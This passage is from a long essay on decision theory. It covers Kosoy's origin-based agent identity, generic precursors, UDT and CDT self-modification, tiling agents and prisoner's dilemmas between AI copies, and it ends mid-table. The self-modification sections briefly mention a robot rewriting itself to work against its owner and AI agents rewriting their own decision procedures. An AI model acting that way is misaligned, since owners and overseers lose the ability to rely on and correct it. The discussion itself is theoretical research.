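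Both views need a limit on how much an origin may vary. Robertson reports that most defenders of Kripke's thesis allow slight variation in a thing's original material but not total variation. Suppose a tripod could have had one different leg, but not two. Had it been made with one different leg, it could presumably have had a second. To block this step, one has to deny that whatever would have been possible, had things been different, is actually possible. *Rethinking Origin Essentialism* considers this a problem for everyone. The same reasoning applies to a precursor. A programmer who had slept an hour less would surely still be the same precursor, but enough small changes would make her somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* adds that the same wood could have become a folding table instead of a pedestal table, and that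 the folding table would intuitively have been a different table. Kosoy doesn't restrict the product in this way, because equation 4 lets *P* output any program.

### A generic precursor

Treating a human programmer as the precursor creates a practical problem, because the successor needs the text of *P*. That text is available if *P* is another program, but a human programmer would have to put a formal model of herself into her AI, which Kosoy thinks is unrealistic. The model would have to reproduce how a brain with about 86 billion neurons arrived at the program. Because *P* takes no input, the model would also have to contain everything she had read and heard that influenced the result.

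Kosoy's substitute is a *generic precursor*, which requires specifying the AI's hardware but not modeling its programmer. She averages over every process that could have loaded a program onto that hardware, giving simpler processes more weight. She promised a follow-up post about this in 2015, but a formula she published in 2014 already contains such a precursor.

The formula measures intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) had extracted the essential features of experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and turned them into a mathematical measure. It scores every mapping from inputs to outputs. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, Kosoy objected that this measure is *Cartesian*, meaning that it places the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent receives inputs and sends outputs, but nothing in the world can damage it. A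 real robot's program is stored in a memory chip that a falling anvil could smash, and somebody had to put the program there.

Kosoy's first replacement gave the agent a model of its own hardware and had it treat the model as evidence about the world. She found that if the agent discovered even a small early departure from the model, it would lose all grounds for trusting its own mind. In her example, an agent's model describes a human brain at the level of particle physics, but the agent then learns that it is a computer simulation accurate only to the level of molecules. The 2014 formula avoids this by using two universes: an ideal one, where the hardware never fails, and a physical one, where the robot's actions have their effects.

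```
I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *I*(*q*) | The intelligence of the program *q* |
| *N* | The specification of the hardware, such as a universal computer with sensor registers whose contents can change in any way after each step |
| *X* | The history of the ideal universe, written as an infinite sequence of numbers that obeys *N* |
| *T* | A program that generates *X*, and so a hypothesis about how the hardware came to hold its program; this is the generic precursor |
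| *Q* | A procedure that reads the agent's program from *X*, for example from the computer's memory at time 0 |
| *Y* | The history of the physical universe, also an infinite sequence of numbers |
| *D* | A program that generates *Y*, and so a hypothesis about the physical universe |
| *U* | The utility of a physical history, from 0 to 1 (in the earlier equations, *U* was the universe program) |
| E_L | The expected value under logical uncertainty |
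| E_D, E_T | Averages over all *D* and all *T*, with more weight on simpler programs |

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The supposition *Q*(*X*(*T*)) = *q* means that the process *T* loaded the program *q*. It plays the same role as *P*() = π in equation 4. E_L is the expected utility under this supposition, given one hypothesis about the loading process and one about the physical universe. E_D then averages over hypotheses about the physical universe. The agent never uses its observations to narrow these down, which makes the measure updateless. E_T then averages over the loading processes that are compatible with the hardware.

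The weights come from the *Solomonoff measure*, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose only two processes are compatible with *N*, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. If *q* has an expected utility of 0.9 under the shorter process and 0.4 under the longer one, its intelligence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8.

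The logical expectation gives more weight to shorter proofs. Kosoy writes the utility in binary and considers a random string of bits that might encode a proof. For each digit, she compares the probability that the string proves "if *T* loaded *q*, this digit is 1" with the probability that it proves "if *T* loaded *q*, this digit is 0". If the only proofs about the first digit are a 20-bit one for 1 and a 22-bit one for 0, that digit has a probability of 0.8 of being 1. The expected utility is the sum of the digits' probabilities of being 1, with the first multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If the second digit has probability 0.5 and the rest have probability 0, the expected utility is 0.4 + 0.125, or 0.525.

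The ideal universe and the physical one do not causally interact, so supposing that *T* loaded *q* can only bear on the physical universe through logic. Kosoy treats *T* as an approximate model of how the physical robot got its program. If a programmer reasons much as *T* does, supposing that *T* loaded *q* makes it more likely that her robot runs *q*.

In plain terms, Kosoy defines an agent's intelligence as the value UDT would assign to the "decision" to create it, judged from the position of the process that creates it. The quotation marks are hers, and the process need not make decisions. A builder who picked the program with the highest score would in effect be using equation 4, with the generic precursor in place of *P*.

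Kosoy also gave a version for agents whose goals are not set in advance. The hardware starts with a utility function in a storage device, and the program reads it after starting up. She calls the program a "proto-agent" before it reads the utility function, because it can't yet identify which other instances count as the same agent. In this version, a shared origin isn't enough to make two instances the same agent, because they might read different goals.

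The generic precursor doesn't settle the disagreement between versions 1 and 2, because *Q* reads the memory at time 0 and somebody has to decide when time 0 is. If time 0 is when the robot is first switched on, *q* is version 1, and version 2 is a later state of the same machine. If time 0 is just after Tuesday's rewrite, *q* is version 2, and version 1 is part of the process that loaded it.

Someone also has to decide how much *N* includes. Kosoy allows it to contain a model of the programmer, but the generic precursor was meant to do without one. If *N* covers only the hardware, the simplest loading processes have most of the weight, and many of them do something trivial, such as filling the memory with zeros. Supposing that a trivial process loaded *q* presumably reveals little about what a programmer would do, so it should add about the same amount to every program's score. The differences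 between scores would then come from the rarer processes that resemble real programming, and Kosoy doesn't estimate how much weight those have. Her formula also received little scrutiny, and one reader whose work she had drawn on replied that they were "mostly lost".

### When the successor can simulate its precursor

Wei Dai's objection that a successor may be able to simulate its precursor applies to any precursor whose source code the successor has. Suppose version 1 spent an hour writing version 2, which then moved to hardware a hundred times as fast. Version 2 can simulate that hour in 36 seconds, and after that it has to reason from suppositions it knows to be false.

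The 2014 formula still produces a number in such cases. If *T* didn't load *q*, then "*T* loaded *q*" is false, and anything follows from it. Each digit of the utility can then be proved to be 1 and also proved to be 0, and the formula compares the lengths of the proofs. This avoids dividing by zero, but the lengths may have little to do with what the agent wants to know. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discussed a similar rule for logical counterfactual mugging, in which the agent accepts the claim with the shorter proof. One commenter asked why an agent should lose money merely because there is a very short proof that a digit of pi is odd or even.

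In that problem, a digit of pi replaces the coin. The same post explains why an AI too weak to compute the digit wants its more powerful successor to pay. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay, so writing the successor amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI thinks the two are equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average. It therefore writes a successor that pays even after proving that the digit is even. The successor pays because of what would happen if the digit were odd, although it knows that this is impossible.

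The post calls this conclusion "pretty startling". A comment in the thread suggests that it is very likely the right answer to the question of what kind of AI to write, but that Wei Dai was asking which theory to follow oneself. Kosoy defines the correct theory as the one a rational precursor would build, so she has good reason to accept the conclusion.

Kosoy tentatively replied to Wei Dai that the successor could evaluate its options at the precursor's level of computing power. This works better if the successor compares programs instead of tables. Suppose someone offers $100 for correctly saying whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. With only the precursor's computing power, a table that says "odd" and a table that says "even" both look worth $50. A program that computes and reports the digit looks worth $100, because the precursor can tell that the program will be correct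 without knowing the answer itself. An agent that follows equation 4′ can therefore choose this program and collect the money, while an agent that follows equation 3 has to guess, even though it has enough power to compute the answer.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) describes a related method that gives some support to Kosoy's reply. The method chooses a policy using a logical inductor's early beliefs, before the inductor has done much computing. In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, it converges on paying, provided the coin is too hard to compute at that stage. But the post calls the method a "dirty hack", and the method relies on trying out different policies to correct mistaken beliefs about them. A successor can't do this with its precursor, because it can't make the precursor produce something else.

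Kosoy also doesn't say in the reply what the right level is when the precursor is a human programmer, whose computing power nobody knows how to compare with a machine's. Setting the level for the generic precursor is no easier, because it averages over fast and slow processes and the 2014 formula counts proofs of any length. If the level is too high, the successor can work out what its precursor produced, and if it is too low, the successor has to choose using very poor estimates.

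Even at the right level, the successor may know that some of its suppositions are false, because a program that can't predict its full output may still know something about it. If version 1 puts a version number on the first line of every program it writes, it can establish this from its own text with almost no computation. Version 2 would then know that version 1 could not have written a program without that line, which rules out every bare lookup table that version 2 has to imagine under equation 3.

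Kosoy met the same difficulty in her later work on finding an AI's user. If a hypothesis about the world implies that a particular person created the AI, then supposing that the person didn't create it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, hoping that some would leave open whether the person created the AI.

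## Self-modification and reflective consistency

Once an agent can rewrite its own program, a definition of the agent must also specify which changes the agent survives. Suppose a company sells identical robots to two owners. One robot then replaces its sorting routine with a faster one that puts every list in the same order as the old one did, while the other robot keeps the old program. Is the upgraded robot still the agent it was, and is it still the same agent as the other robot?

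The answer matters if the robots meet. Suppose they play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner gets 5 if both robots cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its owner gets 6 and the other owner gets 0. Each robot works only for its own owner. Before the upgrade, each could treat its choice as determining both moves, so both would have cooperated.

| What makes two programs the same agent | Is the upgraded robot the same agent as the old one? | Its move against the old one |
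|---|---|---|
| Identical text | No | Defect |
| Same function | Yes | Cooperate, if it can prove that the functions match |
| Shared origin, with the company as precursor | Yes | Cooperate |
| Shared origin, with the old program as precursor | No | Defect |

If identity requires identical text, both robots defect and each owner loses 4 because of the upgrade. An added comment caused the same loss when two programs played this game earlier. The agent would also stop existing whenever somebody corrected a spelling mistake in a comment.

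The same-function standard gives the answer most people would expect, but that answer depends on implementation details. Many fast sorting routines don't preserve the order of items that tie. If the robot ranks its options by value and takes the first, such a routine could make it go right where the old program went left, and the two programs would compute different functions. A mathematical function also has no running time, so this standard treats a robot that answers in a second as the same agent as one that takes a year to give the same answers. One could follow *Notes on "Can you control the past"* and identify the agent with its decision algorithm alone, which presumably leaves out the sorting routine, but one would then have to specify where the decision algorithm ends.

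Under identity by origin, the answer depends on which precursor is chosen. If the precursor is the company, both robots would have been different if the company had written a different program, so the upgraded robot cooperates. If the precursor is the old program, the upgraded robot considers what successor that program should have produced when it rewrote itself. The other robot never rewrote itself, so its move doesn't depend on that choice, and the upgraded robot defects. If both robots upgrade, their moves are linked again, because both successors come from the same program.

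These answers matter less if the robots can cooperate without being the same agent. FairBot and PrudentBot have different policies, but they cooperate by proving things about each other. An upgraded robot could treat older copies as separate agents whose code it can read, without needing to know whether it had survived its own upgrade.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what secures a system's identity when the system can edit the test used to recognise it. For ordinary software, people establish identity from outside, using version histories and cryptographic signatures. In Perrier's formal account, a property can secure identity through an update only if the update never changes whether a system has that property. "Computes this policy" meets that condition for an upgrade to a robot's sorting routine that leaves its choices unchanged, but fails for any upgrade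 that improves those choices.

The criterion "descends from this programmer's program" does better because no later edit can change the past. But it may be too permissive, since a robot that rewrites itself to work against its owner still has the same origin. An edit can also change what the robot knows about its past. Equation 3 requires the successor to have its precursor's text, which a careless rewrite could delete or replace. The robot would then have the same origin but could no longer use it to make decisions.

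### Would a UDT agent rewrite itself?

Kosoy claims in *Identity and quining in UDT* that UDT is not reflectively consistent, because a UDT agent facing the anti-Newcomb problem would choose to modify itself. In that problem, Omega simulates a UDT agent no matter who is playing, so only players that don't use UDT can safely take both boxes. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone had already asked whether a TDT agent that expected such problems would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. This seemed paradoxical to drnickbone, since a TDT agent was not supposed to need rewriting.

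Whether Kosoy's claim is true depends on what happens to the simulated agent. Suppose somebody offers to rewrite the player as a program that always takes both boxes, just before it meets Omega, and the simulated agent gets no such offer. The universe program is then:

```
def U():
    closed_box = 1000000 if UDT("boxes") == "one" else 0
    if UDT("offer") == "accept":
        choice = "both"
    else:
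        choice = UDT("boxes")
    if choice == "one":
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

The player's best policy is to accept the offer but answer "one" if asked about the boxes. The simulated agent is asked only about the boxes, so it answers "one" and Omega fills the closed box. The rewritten player then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Kosoy's claim holds here for the same reason that a UDT builder would write a two-boxing robot for this problem.

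Now suppose the simulated agent gets the same offer before it chooses. It runs the same program on the same input, so it accepts if the player accepts. If both rewrite themselves, the simulated agent takes both boxes, Omega leaves the closed box empty, and the player gets $1,000. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* replied to drnickbone that a TDT agent wouldn't become a CDT agent because its simulation would too.

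| Answer to the offer | Answer about the boxes | Only the player gets the offer | The simulated agent gets it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | One | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Accept | Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Decline | One | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Decline | Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Accepting therefore gains $1,000 in one version and loses $999,000 in the other. If the player assigns probability *s* to the simulated agent having received the same offer, accepting is worth $1,000,000(1 − *s*) + $1,000, and declining is worth $1,000,000. The player should accept only if *s* is below 0.001. So Kosoy's claim depends on the assumption that the player can rewrite itself and the simulated agent almost certainly can't.

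Her description of the problem doesn't obviously support that assumption. Omega simulates what a UDT agent would do "in the player's place", and if the player's place includes an offer of a rewrite, a faithful simulation includes the offer too. Kosoy's version needs the offer to come from outside the problem Omega simulated, for example from a passing programmer whom Omega didn't model.

Even then, the player may not need the rewrite. If it remembers the offer when it reaches the boxes, its input changes from "boxes" to something like "boxes, after an offer". A UDT policy can give a different output for each input, so the player can answer "one" to the first and "both" to the second, and collect $1,001,000 while running its original program. The rewrite only helps a player that forgets the offer or whose later input can't include it. So the claim also requires that the player can act on the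 difference between itself and the simulated agent when it gets the offer, but not when it chooses the boxes.

A player could also make a much smaller change to its program. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined two copies of a program that differ only in a comment giving the program's name, Alice or Bob. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can see that it isn't the simulated program and take both boxes. A player called Alice could therefore rename itself Bob. But this works only if the program reads its own name and uses it in choosing. Like any other rewrite, the renaming also fails if the simulated Alice does the same.

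The UDT player still gets $1,000 less than a CDT player in the original problem, where nobody offers anything. This shortfall is a reason to doubt UDT's definition of the agent, but not in itself a failure of reflective consistency, because a UDT agent that expects the simulated agent to share all its opportunities sees nothing to gain from becoming a different program.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

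A CDT agent, by contrast, will often rewrite itself when it gets the chance. It uses CDT to choose its successor, judging each candidate by what installing it would cause. The successor therefore need not be a TDT or UDT agent, even though those theories do well in Newcomb's problem. People on LessWrong sometimes call this successor "Son of CDT".

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon on Tuesday. It wants its successor to take one box from an Omega that will examine the successor on Wednesday. But it wants the successor to take both boxes from an Omega that examined the original agent on Monday, because the rewrite comes too late to affect that prediction. The best program therefore takes one box if Omega's prediction depends on the agent's code after noon on Tuesday, and both boxes otherwise.

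The successor will keep checking dates for as long as it runs. If it met the Monday Omega ten years later, it would still take both boxes. A UDT agent would take one box from either Omega, provided that Omega made its prediction by running the agent's program.

What the successor treats as known also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. Another commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought that a CDT agent would become something similar to a TDT agent, but with its beliefs at the time of the modification as its starting point. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega rewards the agent if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A CDT agent that rewrites itself before the toss and the prediction gives each result probability 1/2 and installs a successor that pays. A CDT agent that has already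 seen heads installs one that refuses, because it no longer expects to gain anything from being willing to pay. Two agents that began with the same program can therefore permanently differ in whether they pay Omega, just because one rewrote itself later than the other.

The same comment thread has a less exotic example, in which a CDT agent controls nuclear weapons. Once an enemy has destroyed its cities, the agent gains nothing by retaliating. Before any attack, though, it would want to make itself always retaliate, because an enemy that could inspect it would then leave it alone. drnickbone agreed that a CDT agent would commit itself in this way if it had time, but asked why it would bother if it expected the missiles at any second. It would have no reason to, since rewriting itself could no longer affect the enemy's decision.

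One commenter concluded that anyone predicting the behaviour of an AI that uses CDT and can edit itself will be wrong if they assume that it stays a CDT agent. They have to start from the program that the AI would want to become.

### How identity by origin differs

An agent that takes its earlier version as its precursor can closely resemble the CDT agent's successor. Both ask what the earlier version should have produced. Both take one box when Omega examines the resulting program, and both ignore a stranger's program that matches theirs by coincidence.

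They differ when Omega uses a copy of the earlier version. Suppose Omega copies the precursor on Monday, lets the copy produce a successor of its own, and fills the closed box according to what that successor chooses. The original precursor produces its successor on Tuesday. A CDT precursor regards Monday's events as fixed, so it produces a program that takes both boxes. Its copy has done the same by the same reasoning, and the closed box is empty. (A CDT agent that suspected it was itself the copy might reason differently.)

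Kosoy's agent takes one box because its precursor's two runs are linked *logically*, though neither causes the other. If the program *P* had output something else, it would have done so on both Monday and Tuesday.

| What Omega simulates to fill the closed box | UDT agent | CDT agent's successor | Agent that identifies itself by its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's program after the rewrite | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
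| The successor that an earlier copy of the precursor produced | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| A program that matches the player's by coincidence | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |

The result in the middle row depends entirely on what it means for the precursor to have produced something else. If "the precursor" meant one physical event, such as what a particular machine wrote on Tuesday, and only the effects of that event could vary, identity by origin would give the same advice as the CDT agent's successor. Treating the dependence as logical instead gets the agent an extra $999,000 in that row. But Kosoy then also needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, which the CDT agent's successor doesn't need because it only has to know what causes what.

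Logical dependence can extend to precursors that have never had any contact. Wei Dai, in the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, imagined a human-made AI meeting an alien AI in space. Each can arm or not. If only one arms, it conquers the other, and if both do, they waste resources on a stalemate, so the payoffs resemble a prisoner's dilemma. If neither AI can inspect the other, a human designer who follows CDT will build an AI that arms, because nothing she writes affects what the aliens wrote. Wei Dai suggested that on Kosoy's theory, the human-made AI's choice would depend on how strongly its designer's reasoning correlates with the alien designer's. With the payoffs of the robots' game above, staying unarmed is better if the two sides are more than 60% likely to make the same choice. Wei Dai thought this made sense, if somebody could solve the problem of successors that simulate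 their precursors.

The two kinds of agent also treat old information differently. The CDT agent's successor inherits whatever its precursor had learned before the rewrite. Kosoy's equations have no such cut-off, because *P* takes no input and so has observed nothing.

An agent that identifies itself by its origin should seldom want to replace its own decision procedure, because Kosoy defines the correct theory as the one that a rational precursor would build, and a self-modifying agent is a precursor. But an agent can be reflectively consistent and still do badly. Suppose Omega simulates equation 3, the rule under which the successor imagines that its precursor output a lookup table. Somebody offers both the player and the simulated agent a rewrite that would make them take one box. If both accepted, the player would get $1,000,000. But the simulation doesn't run *P*, so the player treats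 the simulated agent's answer as independent of its own and expects to lose $1,000 by accepting. It declines, the simulated agent declines too, and the player takes both boxes and gets $1,000. In the corresponding test of UDT, the UDT player declines a rewrite that would make it take both boxes, and still gets $1,000,000.

An agent that plans to rewrite itself also needs to trust the result, a problem researchers call *tiling agents*. Demski says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time as a tile repeats across a plane. Perrier credits Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares with work on an obstacle that comes from Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent will install a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only on proofs that its actions are safe. The agent can't check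 all those proofs in advance, so it wants a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use Peano arithmetic, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can already prove. It could give the guarantee for a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Knowing the successor's origin doesn't remove the obstacle, because the agent can be certain that it wrote the successor and still be unable to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound.

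### Values about "this copy"

An agent with a sound decision theory may still want to rewrite itself because of what it values. Wei Dai argued in 2023 that *indexical* values, which can be stated only with words such as "me", "here" or "now", are not reflectively consistent. For example, an agent has indexical values if it cares about what happens to this copy of itself and not to the others.

Suppose a machine will copy Ann tonight while she sleeps. One Ann will wake in a red room and the other in a blue room. The Ann in the red room will find a button that pays her $10 and takes $100 from the Ann in the blue room. Tonight, Ann thinks she is equally likely to wake in either room, so she expects to lose $45 if the Ann in the red room presses the button. In the morning, the Ann in the red room cares only about herself and sees a gain of $10. Ann would therefore like to modify herself tonight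 so that she won't press it. Only one Ann has a choice, so the conflict doesn't come from ignoring a correlation between two choices.

A UDT agent avoids the conflict because its utility function scores the whole world and can't refer to "me". It can count both Anns equally and want nobody to press the button, or it can care only about the Ann in the red room and want her to press. Either way, it wants the same thing tonight and in the morning. Wei Dai accepts that a UDT agent can value its copies differently, as long as the weights stay fixed whatever the agent observes. He objects that UDT removes the problem by assuming that agents have no indexical values, although people apparently do.

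Fixed values alone don't make an agent reflectively consistent. An agent that cares only about how much money a charity receives has no indexical values, but if it updates on seeing heads in counterfactual mugging, it will refuse to pay, even though before the toss it would have wanted to turn itself into an agent that pays.

A selfish agent could have a fixed description of itself in its utility function from the start. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* proposed understanding selfishness as caring about the welfare of a particular individual, and saw no difficulty in building a reflectively consistent agent with that goal. Wei Dai replied that he wanted to explain something else, namely how each human comes to care more about himself than about others when nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain.

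A description by origin can provide what the commenter wanted, at least for a robot. Its programmer can write "the robot that I built in this workshop" into its utility function before the robot has observed anything, and the description will keep referring to the same robot as it learns. This settles whose welfare the robot counts, which is separate from what its choice determines. A robot can identify itself by its origin when choosing and still care only about its owner.

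After the copying, both Anns fit the description "whoever came from the woman who went to sleep." An Ann who valued herself under that description would value both, so she wouldn't press the button. She would be reflectively consistent but no longer selfish in Wei Dai's sense.

The description can favour one Ann only if it includes something that happened after the shared origin, such as which body is the original. A rule that always favours the original could also be consistent, but if the Ann in the red room is the copy, she would have to give up her $10 to protect the original. Probably few people who learned they were the copy would accept this.

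Kosoy, replying to Wei Dai, treated disagreements of this kind as failures of rationality. She compared them to the way some people prefer the larger of two distant rewards but switch to the smaller one when it is nearly due. She thought rational copies should be able to negotiate a shared set of values. Ann has good reason to agree to this tonight, but by morning the Ann in the red room knows that she would lose $10 by agreeing and gain nothing.

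## Which copies count as the same agent

The two definitions of identity often agree on whether an agent's choice determines what a similar program does. They agree when Omega has copied the agent or its precursor, but can disagree when the program was not copied from either. In the table, identity by source code means Kosoy's equation 1, which links programs that compute the same function. Identity by origin means equation 3, under which the agent supposes that its precursor output a lookup table.

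| The other program | Same agent by source code? | Same agent by origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Omega copied the finished agent | Yes, because the text is the same | Yes, because Omega would have copied whatever the precursor wrote |
| Omega copied the precursor and ran the copy | Yes, because the copied precursor output the same text | Yes, because a different output from the precursor would have appeared in both places |
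| A stranger wrote an identical program by coincidence | Yes, because the text is the same | No, because the stranger's program doesn't depend on what the precursor wrote |
| A different but symmetric precursor output it | Yes if both programs compute the same function, and otherwise only as far as their outputs correlate | Yes, because what one precursor outputs determines what the other outputs |
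| The same precursor output it, but the two programs have since diverged | Only as far as their outputs still correlate | It depends on why they diverged |

A copy can count as the same agent even if it ran before the agent existed. For example, Omega may have copied the agent's precursor early and filled the closed box according to what the copy's successor chose. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that an agent can control what happens after any place where it runs, but nothing before the earliest one. The copy's successor ran before Omega filled the box, so the agent's choice can determine what went into it.

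Programs that have diverged are harder to classify. Suppose a company installs the same program in two robots, and after a year in different places they have different memories. If memory counts as input, the robots still run the same program and share a policy, so both definitions treat them as the same agent. If a technician then replaces the second robot's program with one that always defects, that robot no longer runs anything the precursor output, so both definitions treat it as a separate agent.

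An agent that identifies itself by its origin does worse if the second robot has rewritten itself to defect. If the agent follows equation 3 with the company as its precursor, it imagines the same lookup table in both robots. A table never rewrites itself, so in the prisoner's dilemma the agent expects the two moves to match. It cooperates and gets 0, instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. It might be able to work out that the other robot has rewritten itself, but equation 3 gives it no way to use this. The agent avoids the mistake if it takes its own latest version as its precursor, since the other robot doesn't descend from that version's decision.

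### Control and concern

The copies whose actions an agent controls need not be the ones it cares about. In Kosoy's equations, the utility *U* specifies what the agent cares about, and the supposition after the vertical bar specifies what varies with its choice. Switching from identity by source code to identity by origin changes only the supposition.

| | The agent's choice determines the other's move | The agent's choice doesn't determine it |
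|---|---|---|
| **The agent cares about the other's payoff** | Two robots with the same program and the same owner | A robot and its owner's old machine, which runs an unrelated program |
| **The agent doesn't care** | Two robots with the same program that work for rival owners | A robot and a stranger's machine, which runs an unrelated program |

Either control or concern can make an agent cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are again 5 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore always raises a player's own payoff by 1, from 5 to 6 or from 0 to 1, and lowers the other player's by 5.

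Let *c* be the probability that the other player cooperates if a selfish agent cooperates, and *d* the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 5*c* to the agent, and defecting is worth 6*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 5*d*. The agent should therefore cooperate if *c* − *d* is above 0.2. If the agent's choice fully determines the other player's move, *c* − *d* is 1, so the agent cooperates however little it cares about the other player.

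If the agent has no influence on the other player but values each unit of the other's payoff at *k* units of its own, it should cooperate when *k* is above 0.2. Defecting gains it 1 but takes 5 from the other player, a loss it values at 5*k*. A LessWrong commenter worked through the case in which *k* is 0.3. Against a player that cooperates, cooperating is worth 6.5 and defecting 6. Against one that defects, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.3. Such an agent therefore cooperates even with a machine that always defects, and gets 0 in money.

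If two copies cooperate, an observer can't tell from this alone whether they care about each other. One way to find out is to replace one of them with a machine that always cooperates. A selfish agent that knows about the replacement will defect, while an agent that cares enough will keep cooperating.

People can easily mistake a difference in what agents care about for a failure of control. In 2011, a LessWrong contributor posed a puzzle about agents that meet in groups of three and can read each other's source code. Cooperating gives each of the other two agents 3 children, while defecting gives the agent itself 2. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible. Suppose two agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT) meet an agent that always defects. Each TDT agent's choice determines what both of them do, so they get 3 children each if they cooperate and 2 each if they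 defect. They therefore cooperate, and the defector gets 8, which is 3 from each of them plus 2 from defecting.

In a population of TDT agents and defectors, the proportions tend towards half and half. Both kinds then average 3.5 children, whereas TDT agents on their own would average 6. Commenters pointed out that each TDT agent had still maximised its own number of children, as it was supposed to. An agent that cared about all its later descendants would have reason to defect when a defector was present. It would have one fewer child now, but the defector would have 2 instead of 8. Its choice would determine the same moves as before, and only its goal would be different.

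### Can copies still cooperate?

A commenter under *Identity and quining in UDT* saw cooperation between copies as the point of quining, and predicted that agents defined by their origin would fail to cooperate with their copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Kosoy gave three answers.

Her main answer was that two agents will cooperate if their precursors are symmetric. Suppose two builders on different continents reason the same way about the same considerations, and each produces a robot that follows Kosoy's theory. Neither builder affects the other. But if one robot supposes that its builder produced a defector, it should infer that the other builder did too, because both followed the same reasoning. In the notation above, *c* is 1 and *d* is 0, so cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1.

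The agent may be just as certain that a coincidental copy's program matches its own, but *d* is different. If the stranger's program cooperates, and would do so whatever the agent's precursor had written, *c* and *d* are both 1. Cooperating is then worth 5 and defecting 6.

An agent may need to stay ignorant of some things to benefit from symmetry. Wei Dai described this problem in 2009 for two agents that reason similarly and play the prisoner's dilemma in turn. If the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first, it can learn the first player's move. Once it is certain of that move, it sees no correlation with its own, so it defects. The first player foresees this and defects too, and each gets a payoff of 1.

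The same thing can happen to robots with symmetric precursors. A robot that simulates the other robot's precursor and finds that the precursor produced a cooperator will set both *c* and *d* to 1, and defect. Kosoy suggests that a successor should estimate its options using only its precursor's computing power. This might prevent the defection, because a precursor can't predict what an equally powerful precursor will produce. Her answer to the commenter therefore relies on the same unfinished theory of logical uncertainty as her equations.

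Kosoy's other way of preserving cooperation uses equation 4′, under which the successor imagines that its precursor output a program instead of a table. Suppose the other player is an ordinary UDT agent that can read the program it is playing against. The successor can compare three things its precursor might have output:

| Imagined program | What the UDT opponent does | The successor's payoff |
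|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defects, because it gets 6 instead of 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defects, because it gets 1 instead of 0 | 1 |
| A UDT agent | Cooperates, because the two moves match | 5 |

Equation 4′ selects the UDT agent, which the successor then runs. Equation 3 can't, because it selects only from tables. Any table's move against this opponent is the same regardless of what the opponent does, so the opponent has no reason to cooperate with it.

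This works only if the UDT agent can respond to what it reads. Suppose instead that the players can't see each other's programs, and that the successor assigns probability *m* to the UDT agent cooperating. Imagining a UDT agent in its own place is worth 5*m* + (1 − *m*), or 1 + 4*m*, because the two players would make the same choice. Imagining a program that always defects is worth 1 + 5*m*, so under equation 4′ the successor now defects. Even when the opponent can read the successor's program, it sees equation 4′ rather than UDT, and it may defect if it can't work out that equation 4′ will end up running UDT.

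Kosoy's remaining answer was that it isn't always rational for a builder to make her robot cooperate with a copy. If the match is a coincidence, the builder does better with a robot that defects. Kosoy noted that a precursor that follows UDT wouldn't build a UDT agent in that situation.

Two coincidental copies do worse if both follow this advice. Each robot treats the other's program as independent of its own builder's choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 5 each. Kosoy's standard allows this loss because neither builder could have prevented it by writing a different program.

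How much this matters depends on how often such coincidences occur. There are 2^8,000 possible texts of 1,000 bytes, so two long programs will almost never match by luck. When they do match, usually one was copied from the other, both builders drew on the same source, or both reasoned in the same way. Identity by origin still permits cooperation when one program was copied from the other or when both builders reasoned in the same way. The difficult cases are those in which two builders share part of their reasoning, such as a published decision theory, but decide separately.

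### A prisoner's dilemma with three players

Wei Dai described a case of this kind in August 2009, in a comment on Yudkowsky's sketch of TDT. Omega has created two AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants to maximise paperclips and the other staples, so neither cares about the other's goal. A human player designs a third AI, and Omega's AIs can read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either whom it is facing. The payoffs are the 5, 1, 6 and 0 used above.

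Suppose the human submits an AI that always defects. Each of Omega's AIs knows that, if Omega picks it, it is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or the defector. It must choose one move for both cases. If it cooperates, so does the other TDT agent, and it gets 5 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, even though they know exactly what the human submitted.

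| What the human submits | Omega's AIs | Payoff to the human's AI when it plays | Average payoff to Omega's AIs when they play |
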